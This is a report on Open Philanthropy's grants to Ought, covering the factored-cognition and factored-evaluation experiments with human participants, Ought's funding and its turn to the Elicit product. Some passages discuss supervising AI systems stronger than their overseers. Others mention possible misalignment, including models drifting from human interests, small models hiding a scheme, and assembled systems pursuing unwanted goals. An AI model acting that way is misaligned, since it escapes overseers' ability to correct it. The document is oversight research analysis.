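# Open Philanthropy's grants to Ought, 2018–2020: factored cognition, Elicit and what the alignment research delivered

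## The three grants and the idea behind them

Between May 2018 and January 2020, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totaling $3,118,333 to Ought, a small research nonprofit in San Francisco. Each was for general support, so Ought could spend the money on any of its work. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, had founded Ought to study how machine learning could help people think. Open Philanthropy funded this research through its program on risks from advanced AI because the work might also help people learn to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

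Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, says it has given more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The three grants to Ought total less than 0.1% of that, but they made up most of Ought's funding in its early years.

### Factored cognition

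Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes factored cognition as an attempt to answer difficult questions by giving small pieces of the thinking to agents "who don't know the big picture." In an example with invented figures, a town council wants to know whether new LED street lamps would pay for themselves within ten years. The person who receives the question asks a second person what it costs to replace a lamp and a third how much a new lamp saves in a year. The second looks up the cost and replies $200. The third splits the question again and learns from three more people that the new lamp draws 60 watts less, that street lamps burn for 4,000 hours a year and that electricity costs 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The person who looks up the electricity price never learns that the question is about lamps. The third person works out that a new lamp saves 240 kilowatt-hours, or $30, a year.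 The first compares the $300 saved over ten years with the $200 cost and answers yes.

In Ought's design, each participant works alone for perhaps 15 minutes and can write notes, reply or ask further subquestions. Participants receive long documents as pointers, which they open only as far as necessary. The short time limit prevents anyone from building up a private understanding of the whole problem, so all the reasoning has to pass through written questions and answers, where other people can check it and a machine could later learn to imitate it.

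Street lamps are an easy case. When Stuhlmüller presented the project in the spring of 2018, his example of a hard case was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who has read that far has solved many simpler problems and picked up concepts and hunches along the way, and it is not clear how a crowd of strangers with 15 minutes each could replace that student. A tree of questions can in principle carry out any computer algorithm, but nobody knew whether people who each saw only a fragment of the problem could come up with the right algorithm.

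### Amplification and distillation

The link to AI safety came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, who had proposed a training scheme called iterated distillation and amplification. It starts with a model, M(0), that can answer simple questions. In the amplification step, a person takes on a harder question and delegates subquestions to several copies of M(0). Together they are slower than M(0) but can answer more questions. In the distillation step, engineers train a new model, M(1), to imitate the combined system but answer faster. The process then repeats, with copies of each new model helping the person in the next round. Stuhlmüller expected that in practice the training would need more than plain imitation.

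Distillation reduces the number of participants needed. If every participant delegates to two helpers, a tree ten levels deep below the first question needs 2,047 participants, and each further level roughly doubles the number. With distillation, each round needs only one person and two copies of the latest model, and M(10) is still supposed to answer as the whole tree would have.

Amplification might let people supervise an AI system stronger than themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* (2023), the published abstract of a grant for the same line of research, attributes the trouble with existing methods to the overseer's limits. A person can judge a system's work only while they understand it, and the system can drift away from human interests once its cognitive resources exceed the overseer's. Under amplification, a person working with several copies of M(n) oversees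 M(n+1), and this combination is meant to stay more capable than the model in training at every round. The person has to judge only small steps, never a whole answer beyond human understanding.

The argument depends on two assumptions. It must be possible to break hard thinking into small pieces, and each new model must copy the combined system faithfully, because later models would inherit any error. Ought tested the first assumption with people standing in for the AI. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that success would not by itself have produced a safe AI system. But failure would have removed the basis for Christiano's scheme, and finding that out with human participants required far fewer resources than finding it out with advanced AI.

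### The first grant

Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, the write-up of the $525,000 grant of May 2018, gives four reasons for the grant. Open Philanthropy considered research on deliberation and amplification important and neglected. Christiano was excited by Ought's plan, "and we trust his judgement." The plan looked flexible, and Stuhlmüller seemed ready to notice problems and adjust. Open Philanthropy also saw what it called minor indications that Ought was well run, including an affiliation with the Stanford professor Noah Goodman and a place in the Stanford-StartX accelerator.

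The money, together with a separate grant from Christiano, was to pay for three or four new staff and last one to three years. Open Philanthropy did not expect many academic papers and said it would treat any as a bonus. Ought planned to publish its results, code and thinking online instead. It also expected to start with concepts and prototypes and become more empirical and "application-driven" over time, if the research allowed. A small number of journal articles would be consistent with these expectations, as was Ought's later decision to build a product.

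Daniel Dewey, the program officer who investigated the grant, was to check in with Stuhlmüller once a year, together with a technical adviser. Dewey would ask about hiring, progress in research, implementation and testing, changes of plan, and whether other researchers had noticed Ought's work or were building on it. In deciding whether to give more support, Open Philanthropy would weigh research progress above other measures of success. If Ought wanted to hire more people, or to extend its funding after two to two and a half years, Dewey would lean strongly toward more support, provided the research progress "looks impressive to us and our technical advisors."

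A test of this kind is defensible for a new organization with an open-ended question, since milestones set in May 2018 might have been the wrong ones by the end of the year. But it gives outsiders nothing to check, because Open Philanthropy did not describe a result that would have counted against factored cognition and left the judgment to advisers, including Christiano.

### The renewals

Open Philanthropy renewed its first grant twice within about twenty months. In November 2019 it recommended $1,000,000 over two years. In a three-sentence write-up, it stated the amount, described Ought's research (misprinted as "factored condition") as relevant to AI alignment, and referred to the earlier grant. The questions from 2018 were not answered publicly. Dewey may well have been impressed, but Open Philanthropy did not mention the test in the write-up.

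Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* records the third and largest grant, $1,593,333, in January 2020. The text is hardly longer than the November one. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as in its past write-ups, and since the November text contains none, the reasons are those of May 2018. The second and third grants totaled about $2.59 million, nearly five times the first, but the public reasoning for them was a small fraction of the length.

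Short write-ups had become common at Open Philanthropy. Its *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* explains that two blog posts on why AI risk deserved funding had taken one author more than 70 hours, plus time from many others, and still gave only an outline. That is a fair reason not to write an essay about every grant, but a paragraph on what Ought had found since 2018 would have taken much less time.

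A committee set the size of the 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and "trusted outside advisors" who read material from the grantees, met to discuss it and then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organizations. They could also vote to save part of the budget. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes instead of seeking a majority or consensus, so that individual judgments kept their weight. The unusual amount, $1,593,333, looks like a result of this averaging.

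Open Philanthropy said it had set up the committee because it found the right size of grant hard to judge and thought it was giving these organizations less oversight and vetting than it should. Another reason was that other donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. The committee ran until February 2022.

Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists the 2020 grant as $1,333,333, which is $260,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. Ought credited exactly $260,000 of its Open Philanthropy money to a partnership with Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, and Effective Giving, a nonprofit that advised him, so Good Ventures presumably listed only its own expected share. The Delo money never arrived. In an update to Karnofsky's (2019) post, *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, Open Philanthropy explains that it dropped the partnership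 after prosecutors charged Delo, and that Moskovitz and Tuna covered all the grants it had expected to share with him. Open Philanthropy's larger figure is therefore correct.

### Christiano as adviser, donor and board member

Christiano had proposed the idea that Ought was testing. He also advised Open Philanthropy, gave money to Ought and sat on its board. In its 2018 write-up, Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was its technical adviser and was also funding Ought, but it did not mention his board seat. He already held the seat by then. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Ought Inc* list him as an unpaid board member in the year ending February 2018, and Stuhlmüller publicly named him as a board member in talks that spring. But a reader of the write-up alone would have taken Christiano for an outside expert who liked the project enough to donate. Neither of the renewal texts mentions him.

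In 2019 Christiano made a public appeal for Ought, disclosing that he was a donor and board member but not mentioning Open Philanthropy. He argued that machine learning produces systems that pursue a measurable objective, much as a hired expert pursues whatever the employer rewards. If the employer cannot tell good work from bad, the expert has no reason to reveal what they know. Ought was by then testing factored evaluation, in which a judge who cannot assess an answer splits the assessment into subquestions and uses the same method to reward good answers to them. Christiano considered this a major part of his best guess about how to align AI, and wanted it to work with human experts before AI systems became powerful enough to replace them. He acknowledged that the experiments might lead him to reject the scheme, but thought the work would improve delegation among people even if it did not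 matter for alignment. He thought Ought was probably the best use of an additional dollar in AI safety, and estimated that it spent around $1 million a year.

There is a good case for having relied on Christiano. Few people worked on amplification in 2018, and nobody knew it better. In its essay on "hits-based" giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes, Open Philanthropy had argued that one strength of philanthropy is that it can support work whose importance is clear only to people with deep knowledge of it. It had also warned readers there that it did not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. Christiano did not stand to gain financially, since he drew no pay from Ought and gave it $900,000 in the 2020 round alone. Dewey also had his own reasons. In 2017 he had written, with roughly 75% confidence, that teaching AI systems to reason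 from humans looked more promising than the mathematical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety group.

The worry is more about ideas than money. Even an honest researcher who has built an agenda will tend to find a test of it exciting and its early results encouraging. Christiano's judgment was one of the four parts of the 2018 case. The first part also relied on his judgment, because Open Philanthropy referred readers to an essay by him on why amplification was relevant to alignment. If he was wrong about amplification, both parts failed, and the renewal test was poorly suited to catching the mistake.

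The obvious remedy would have been a written opinion from a competent skeptic, but Open Philanthropy published none. Its conflict-of-interest policy can require an independent reviewer or a recusal, but those rules apply to grant investigators, and Christiano was not one. The rules may also have been written after the grants were made. Open Philanthropy's description of the 2020 committee does not name its members, so it does not show whether Christiano had a vote.

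### The other donors and Ought's accounts

Other funders gave Ought much smaller sums. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from pooled donations within the effective altruism movement, gave $10,000 in November 2018. Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) calls the approach "interesting and worth trying" and the team strong, but says Ought needed hires more than money. The fund gave another $50,000 the next spring. Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) says the fund wanted to help Ought diversify its funding, because almost all of it came from two sources. The Future of Life Institute awarded $225,000 for research on factored cognition to Owain Evans of Oxford, who also sat on Ought's board. Evans's curriculum vitae (2020) lists the grant as running from 2018 to 2021 and held jointly with Stuhlmüller.

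In 2020 Ought announced that it had raised $3.8 million. This included the two Open Philanthropy renewals, $900,000 from Christiano, $150,000 from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, $100,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $40,000 from smaller donors. Open Philanthropy and Christiano together supplied 92 percent of the total, so the effort to broaden Ought's support had made little progress.

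The longer list of names also adds little independent evidence that the work was good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) covers both its own grant and Tallinn's, and gives no reasons for either. Six recommenders had estimated how much good additional money would do at each organization, in a procedure designed to favor groups that at least one of them was excited about. The funders were a small community and read one another's judgments. One of the six recommenders, Oliver Habryka, had earlier answered public questions about the Long-Term Future Fund's grants.

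The tax filings that ProPublica has collected show what the money did to Ought's finances.

| Year ending February | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $118,275 | $82,477 | $35,719 |
| 2019 | $809,500 | $546,024 | $292,751 |
| 2020 | $4,745,714 | $1,183,867 | $3,835,849 |
| 2021 | $1,778,546 | $1,174,218 | $4,425,979 |

Christiano's estimate of about $1 million a year was close to what Ought actually spent. At the end of 2019 Ought planned to spend around $2.5 million in 2020, but its expenses in the year to February 2021 were less than half of that and slightly below the year before. Its reserves grew to cover more than three years of spending at that rate. After the two large renewals, Ought's accounts were still consistent with the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 remark that it was short of hires more than money.

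## The experiments with human participants, 2018 to 2020

When Open Philanthropy made its first grant, Ought had barely tested factored cognition with people. In July 2018 Ought reported only informal trials in which one person did all the splitting of the question into parts. That person knew the main question throughout, so Ought could not learn from these trials how much harder the work becomes when each participant sees only a fragment. Over the next year and a half Ought ran group experiments, first on producing answers and later on judging them.

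### Mosaic

Mosaic was Ought's web app for building trees of questions and answers. In late 2018 Ought used it for seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. They opened one question's workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds instead of the 15 minutes in Ought's original design.

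A person working alone needs five to ten minutes for a question of this kind. Ought found that a group dividing the question among its members needed at least one to two hours, or about twelve times as long, and the participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Dividing a question adds work because everyone has to read their part without context and write an answer for someone who has seen different information.

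The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought now preferred to limit how much text could enter or leave a workspace, for instance to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", participants who knew the full background and directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. Oracles save a lot of time, but the organizers have to guess in advance which branches are easy, and if they guess wrong they may skip the branch where splitting would have failed.

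Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard." It was confident that participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the sessions had not reached the central difficulty. That suspicion seems right, because anyone in the group could have read the whole passage in a few minutes, which is far less demanding than Stuhlmüller's example of a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook.

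### Relay

In Ought's other experiment of late 2018, participants worked one after another rather than in a tree. They used Relay, a web app that Ben Goldhaber, a contractor, built from an idea by the programmer Buck Shlegeris. Each participant had a ten-minute turn on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. They read the puzzle and any notes and code that earlier players had left, added something, and handed over to the next player.

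In all, 98 users signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, solving four. Goldhaber and Evans later reported slightly higher totals of 103 players and 48 hours of work in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*.

Solving four problems out of 40 is a better result than it sounds. The attempts on each problem added up to about 70 minutes on average, and Goldhaber and Evans thought that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five attempts, so it is unknown whether a longer chain would have solved them. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles under any conditions, and Ought had no comparison group of people working alone.

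The individual chains are more informative than the total. The longest had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code survived to the end because it was hard to understand the program and find the bug within ten minutes. One player recalled spending an entire turn reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when the next step was clear and did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Factored cognition is supposed to work this way, but someone earlier in the chain had to understand the problem well enough to see that it called for a test for primes.

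Goldhaber said the experiment had not shown much about the larger scientific question. The groups had struggled, and the cause might have been the problems, the teams or the software.

### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation. In a generation experiment, a participant might have to list all the nouns in a sentence. In the evaluation version, the participant has to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

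Ought gave four reasons for the change in an October 2019 update. First, where experts can already produce good answers, it makes little sense to rebuild their ability out of small pieces, and the same is true of machine-learning systems if someone can judge their answers. Second, judging is often easier than solving; a finished Sudoku, for example, is easier to check than to solve. Third, the trees became enormous for any interesting task. Ought could shrink them by letting oracles answer whole branches while an adversary looked for a branch where splitting failed, but that experiment was already close to factored evaluation. Fourth, a model that cannot copy a human demonstration exactly will make imperfect attempts, and the demonstration alone does not determine which attempt is better. A judge can choose between two attempts, and that choice can serve as a reward in training.

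These are good reasons, but the switch also changed what the experiments could establish. A group that picks the better of two answers has not shown that it could have found either one. The experts now come up with the answers, and the open question is whether a judge who knows much less can keep them honest. That is closer to the problem of supervising an advanced AI system, but it does not address Stuhlmüller's textbook problem.

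### The record-review game

Ought's main experiment of 2019 was a game about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge has to say what the reviewer thinks of a record but may read no more than 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who have read the whole review each propose an answer. One is honest, and the other is malicious and tries to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. Neither may misquote the review or lie about where a quotation comes from, so the judge can rely only on quotations.

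The judge may ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question again gets two answers, one honest and one malicious, and a different judge chooses between them by the same procedure. The game ends only if some judges further down can decide without asking any questions.

At a conference in June 2019, Stuhlmüller demonstrated the method with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. A judge has to decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert answers that the approach had fundamental problems, the other that it could have succeeded if military commanders had not opposed it. Both answers sound plausible to someone who has not read the article. The judge asks for the best argument for one side and learns that the television program *MythBusters* built a boat from the material. Another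 judge has to assess the strength of this argument and asks whether the program's makers doubted that the method would work at full scale. Here the experts can only offer quotations. One expert quotes a passage about the material being bulletproof, and the other quotes a passage about the makers building a small boat but doubting that an aircraft carrier was possible. The second answer is plainly better, and the judges of the larger questions can use it to decide them.

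Stuhlmüller hoped to have "relatively conclusive evidence" within about a year on whether the scheme could work for limited sets of questions. By October, Ought had acknowledged it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably even for reading comprehension.

The trees again became too large. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months, asked 42 subquestions, and still had no answer to the main question. Ought responded with a version of the game in which the two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree and concede the rest. This allows games to finish, but a win depends on the experts having conceded the right branches.

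Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but participants found tricks that suited Pitchfork reviews and the particular rules. Even skilled participants made careless mistakes, so Ought planned to give the same task to several people and combine their answers. It also decided that its own staff would design the strategies and test them one layer at a time. The researcher William Saunders and the participant Mati Roy proposed one strategy, in which the experts would start by writing out a complete argument in a standard format for judges to check. Ought's next experiment took much the same form.

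Alongside the game, Ought trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to split questions. A system built on it answered about 30 percent of a set of complex web questions correctly. On numerical estimates, such as the weight of all the world's beards, the model's steps matched human steps 15 percent of the time.

### The film-review experiment

In January 2020, Ought reported its last experiment with human participants in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Saunders and five colleagues. The judges now checked finished arguments about Roger Ebert film reviews instead of asking questions, and each judge saw only one step of an argument.

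An expert read a whole review and wrote a root claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true, or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then built a claim tree to support it, whether or not it was true. A second expert added rebuttals, which had to be quotations from the same review. Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims supported the root claim, and quotations supported each subclaim. Some judges rated how likely a subclaim was, given its quotations, and others rated how likely the root claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true.

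One of the false root claims, in Ought's simplified version, was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Under it stood four subclaims:

- The reviewer stresses the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer stresses its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

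Of the five steps to check in this tree, four go from quotations to subclaims. The flaw is in the fifth, which goes from the subclaims to the root claim. The reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic view of history, not its politics, and none of the subclaims connects the two. The judges overlooked this flaw, and the second expert had no way to point it out, because no single quotation from the review would have shown that something was missing.

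Ought analyzed 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees. At least four people rated each step, and Ought combined their ratings by taking a chosen percentile. If four judges gave 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, for example, the 25th percentile would be 17.5 percent. A step passed if this figure exceeded a chosen threshold, and a tree passed only if all its steps did, which Ought called a weakest-link rule.

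Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each depth it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80 percent. At depth 2, the best settings were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 percent. With seven or eight ratings per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest rating. A typical tree had about 32 ratings, and one judge's very low rating was usually enough to reject the claim.

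With these settings, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, was 10/11, or 91 percent. Recall, the share of true claims accepted, was 10/24, or 42 percent. The judges classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly (10 true claims accepted and 24 false ones rejected), an accuracy of 69 percent.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
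|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile, threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The published counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees instead of 49, but two trees make little difference here. Rejecting every claim would give 51 percent accuracy, so the depth-0 result is close to worthless, as it should be. In a separate test, participants who saw only the root claims guessed 20 of 51 correctly, which confirms that they could not tell true claims from false ones without evidence. Participants judged the claims better when they had arguments and quotations.

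### Why the result is weak

The 91 percent figure is based on 11 accepted claims. Even if Ought had fixed the settings beforehand, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 62 to 98 percent. But Ought saw the data first and then chose the settings that worked best on these same trees. Other reasonable settings did much worse. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent, precision at depth 2 fell to 60 percent and accuracy to 59 percent.

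The results were this sensitive because the judges disagreed so much. Ought had expected combining several ratings to smooth out occasional errors, but different judges gave very different ratings to the same step. The judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average rating was usually above 50 percent even for claims that the experts knew to be false.

The comparison between depths matters most for factored cognition, because the method has to work better as arguments are split further. Depth 2 yielded one more true claim and one fewer false one than depth 1, and Ought said its results did not show whether the two depths differed significantly. Depth 2 also had an advantage, because judges rating a root claim there could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, while those at depth 1 saw 200 of each. The experiment is therefore hardly any evidence that a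 deeper tree helps judges, though it is evidence that people can use quotations to judge a claim, which was not in doubt.

Ought employees wrote both the claims and the trees. They knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Ought reasonably pointed out that the ambiguous results do not suggest that the claims were especially convenient. But the claims were also close to the text, so the results may not carry over to arguments with longer chains of inference.

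Even better judges would struggle to avoid some of the errors. In one review, the words "kids" and "brats" suggested that a group of activists were in high school, although the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence that they were adults was scattered across perhaps 5,000 characters of text, so no 200-character quotation could correct the false impression. Ought proposed letting experts rebut with their own claims and building larger trees for indirect evidence.

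Under the weakest-link rule, the larger a sound tree is, the more likely judges are to reject it wrongly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every claim above the lowest level rests on four subclaims, and that judges wrongly reject 1 percent of sound steps, independently of one another. A sound depth-2 tree has five steps, so it passes with a probability of 0.99⁵, or 95 percent. A depth-3 tree has 21 steps and passes 81 percent of the time, while a depth-5 tree has 341 steps and passes 3 percent of the time. If judges wrongly reject 5 percent of sound steps, these figures fall to 77 percent, 34 percent and practically zero, respectively.

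Ought hoped that depth-5 trees would eventually be reliable for more claims than depth-2 trees. To accept 90 percent of sound depth-5 trees in this example, judges could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 3,200. The film-review judges fell far short of that. If all steps were equally likely to fail, a recall of 42 percent with 4.2 steps per tree would mean that about 19 percent of steps in true trees failed. Some of these failures came from the experts who built the trees, not the judges.

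A more lenient rule would accept more true claims but also more false ones. A malicious expert needs only one bad step that judges overlook. Splitting the argument into more steps makes the bad one easier to find only if it also makes that step simpler. In the film-review trees, many single steps were still complex enough to mislead the judges, although Ought had bet that splitting would simplify them.

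### The end of the experiments

Open Philanthropy recommended its first renewal in November 2019, the month after Ought acknowledged that it had not shown factored evaluation to be reliable. It recommended the second in January 2020, the same month as the film-review report. It is unclear from the dates and the brief write-ups how much the results influenced either renewal, if at all.

In the January report, Ought said that next time it wanted to fix the settings in advance, have people write claims independently of the trees, and perhaps start with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. It ran no more of these experiments. That October, Ought (2020) wrote of "wrapping up factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019", so they were already over when the January report came out. It did not say in October why it had stopped. The only later entries on Ought's project page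 are two tools for language-model programs from 2022.

In *AMA Ought*, a public question session in August 2022, someone asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition outside Ought's product. Ought's staff named several interested researchers elsewhere, including Sam Bowman at New York University, but did not explain why their own experiments with people had ended.

Evans (2020) shared the film-review results on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The post drew a single comment, about three years later, from Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates about alignment. Dai asked whether this had been Ought's final update on the experiments, what had happened, and what it implied for alignment schemes built on factored cognition. The results did not seem very conclusive to Dai, and the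 further experiments Ought had talked about never appeared. Nobody from Ought had replied under the post by September 2025, and Stuhlmüller, who posts as stuhlmueller, had not addressed the question in his recent comments as of March 2026.

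## The turn to Elicit and its sale in 2023

Ought's experiments with people broke off suddenly, but its move into products was more gradual. Open Philanthropy described Ought's goal in 2018 as doing research and building tools that use machine learning for deliberation. Stuhlmüller thought that people would ultimately use AI to make wise decisions, and that a concrete picture of this could guide more theoretical research. Ought called itself a "research-product hybrid" when it announced its $3.8 million round in February 2020. Its examples of questions that AI might help with included whether to buy a house and whether eating a lot of bread is really so bad.

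By then the experiments with people were over, and at the end of the month Ought still had slightly more than the full amount of the round in reserve. Open Philanthropy's two renewals therefore in effect paid for what came afterwards, which was allowed because the grants were for general support. The experiments with people cost far less than the $3.1 million.

### From forecasting to literature review

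Ought first turned to judgmental forecasting. Its *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) defines this as forecasting that relies heavily on intuition and qualitative beliefs, usually because nobody has the right data to train a statistical model. Ought argued that forecasts lie behind almost every decision. A company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertising, for example, compares the revenue it expects with and without the ads.

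The other reason had more to do with alignment. A model that imitates human forecasters probably won't become much better than they are. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, needs quick feedback, and a forecast about 2040 gets none for years. Ought expected to need unproven methods such as factored cognition or debate to exceed human performance, and it saw forecasting as a good place to test them.

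The first version of Elicit was more modest. A user entered a few beliefs, such as a 30 percent chance that something would happen before 2030, and Elicit turned them into a probability curve and showed other beliefs that the curve implied. The user could then correct whatever looked wrong, attach notes and keep old versions to learn from later. People did nearly all the thinking, but Ought planned for language models to suggest subquestions and eventually whole breakdowns of a problem, which the user would accept or reject. Ought also built Ergo, a Python library for combining judgmental forecasts with statistical models. In *Delegate a forecast*, Ought offered to make forecasts for other people to find out whether they would want to hand over such questions.

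By December 2020 Ought was already testing a new tool, a research assistant built on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Ought's chief operating officer, Jungwon Byun, invited LessWrong readers to try it in her post *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* (jungofthewon, 2020). Over the following year Ought rebuilt Elicit around scientific literature reviews.

Ought said in August 2022 that it had dropped Ergo because, for many questions, the bottleneck had turned out to be the research and reasoning behind a good forecast, not the forecasting software. Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022) gives three reasons for starting with literature reviews: researchers wanted help with them most, established methods for doing them existed, and extending knowledge requires knowing what is already known. By April 2022 Elicit was Ought's only project.

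### Why the experiments with people stopped

None of this explains why Ought gave up its experiments with human participants. Ought came closest to explaining it in the 2022 question session, in an answer about why it was building a product. It recalled that in the earlier work, choosing a task had felt about as hard as choosing the method to test. When an experiment failed, Ought could not easily tell whether the task should have been simpler or whether splitting up the thinking did not solve the problem. The findings "seemed brittle" and unlikely to hold up in real use. A product makes choosing a task easier because users bring their own.

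Stuhlmüller, writing as stuhlmueller, called Elicit the natural continuation of the human experiments, now that language models could do the small pieces of work.

Beyond that, the reasons have to be inferred. The film-review results were inconclusive, and the improvements Ought had in mind would have taken many more hours of human labor, so disappointment probably played a part. Better language models cannot have been the original reason, because OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, months after the experiments had ended, and GPT-2 had done poorly on Ought's own tests. GPT-3 does help explain why Ought never went back to human participants. Ought's 2022 account is plausible, but Ought gave it two and a half years after the decision, while explaining the merits of its product.

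### What Elicit did for a user

In 2022 a researcher could type a question into Elicit and get a table of relevant papers, then add columns, such as the number of participants in each study, which Elicit filled in from the papers. Elicit could also summarize findings and export references. It drew its papers from Semantic Scholar, a free academic database. One participant in the question session complained that Elicit had missed studies in fields they knew.

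Someone else asked Ought for a typical task that it would give to one of the smaller models inside such a system. Ought chose the question "Was this a double-blind study?" In a double-blind study, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. The question splits into smaller ones:

- Was the treatment hidden from the people taking part?
  - Did the study use a placebo?
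    - Which parts of the paper discuss placebos?
      - Does this particular paragraph report one?
  - Could people tell which group they were in?
- Was the treatment also hidden from the researchers?

Suppose a paper on caffeine contains the sentence "Half the participants received identical capsules filled with flour." At the bottom of the tree of questions, a model is asked whether that paragraph mentions a placebo, and it needs only that paragraph to answer. It answers yes, states how confident it is and marks the phrase about the capsules. Another model higher in the tree combines this answer with evidence about what the participants knew. If the final answer is wrong, a user can look for the step that failed, and checking the placebo answer takes seconds.

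Ought offered this example to illustrate the approach, and the product may not have worked that way in every part. The example is also much easier than the cases that had troubled Ought in 2019. The question can be split using a standard definition, and the evidence is usually in a few sentences of the methods section. The film-review judges had made mistakes when the evidence was scattered or when something was missing from an argument.

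More than 45,000 people had tried Elicit by August 2022, and about 10,000 used it each month. Users reported that it saved them one to two hours a week. Ought used contractors and user ratings to check Elicit's answers, and thought it would probably run something like a randomized trial later. Until then, the figures were decent evidence that people found Elicit useful, but weaker evidence that it improved their research.

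### The case for alignment

Ought claimed that Elicit would help with alignment by testing decomposition in practice and by improving the reasoning of people working on AI risk and policy.

In end-to-end training, engineers optimize a whole system for its final results. Ought considered it safer to build systems from steps that people can check, an approach called decomposition, but developers would choose it only if it performed as well. Stuhlmüller therefore wanted to push decomposition as far as each generation of language models allowed and match or exceed what end-to-end training could do. If Elicit managed this, other developers might copy the approach out of self-interest.

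Elicit's popularity could not settle the matter, however, because a researcher who gets a useful table of studies cannot tell whether one large model would have produced a better one. Ought acknowledged that the features most useful to customers might teach it nothing new about alignment, that the best fix for some product problems might be a bigger model, and that it ran some risk of splitting up tasks where this did not help. It thought combining product and research had been good for both, but that it would probably find these choices harder as a for-profit company. Thirteen months later, it moved Elicit into a for-profit company.

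The argument about better reasoning was that AI tends to improve fastest where success is easy to measure, as with clicks or sales. Without deliberate effort, AI would give less help to people judging whether a policy is wise than to people trying to sell things. Elicit was meant to correct some of that imbalance before much more powerful systems arrived.

### The objections of 2022

The bluntest question in the August 2022 session was why Ought's work "won't kill us all." Ought was trying to automate open-ended reasoning, and many alignment researchers fear an AI system that can plan its way through vague, complicated problems. Ought replied that the danger lay in having such systems without knowing how to direct them, and that its method was meant to provide a way to do so. Small models would do well-defined jobs, and developers would not train them jointly to improve a single final score.

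The questioner still worried that the small models might themselves be misaligned, and that even if they were not, the whole assembly might be very good at pursuing something nobody wanted. Ought answered that smaller models are less likely to hide a scheme and easier to inspect, and that narrow tasks make it easier to collect good feedback and look for failures. These are reasons to expect less risk from each part, but they do less to address the risk from the whole, since a chain of individually sensible steps can still lead to a bad plan. The questioner also suggested that Elicit might be safe because it only gave advice. Ought did not accept this argument, saying that for a very capable AI system there is little difference between giving advice and acting.

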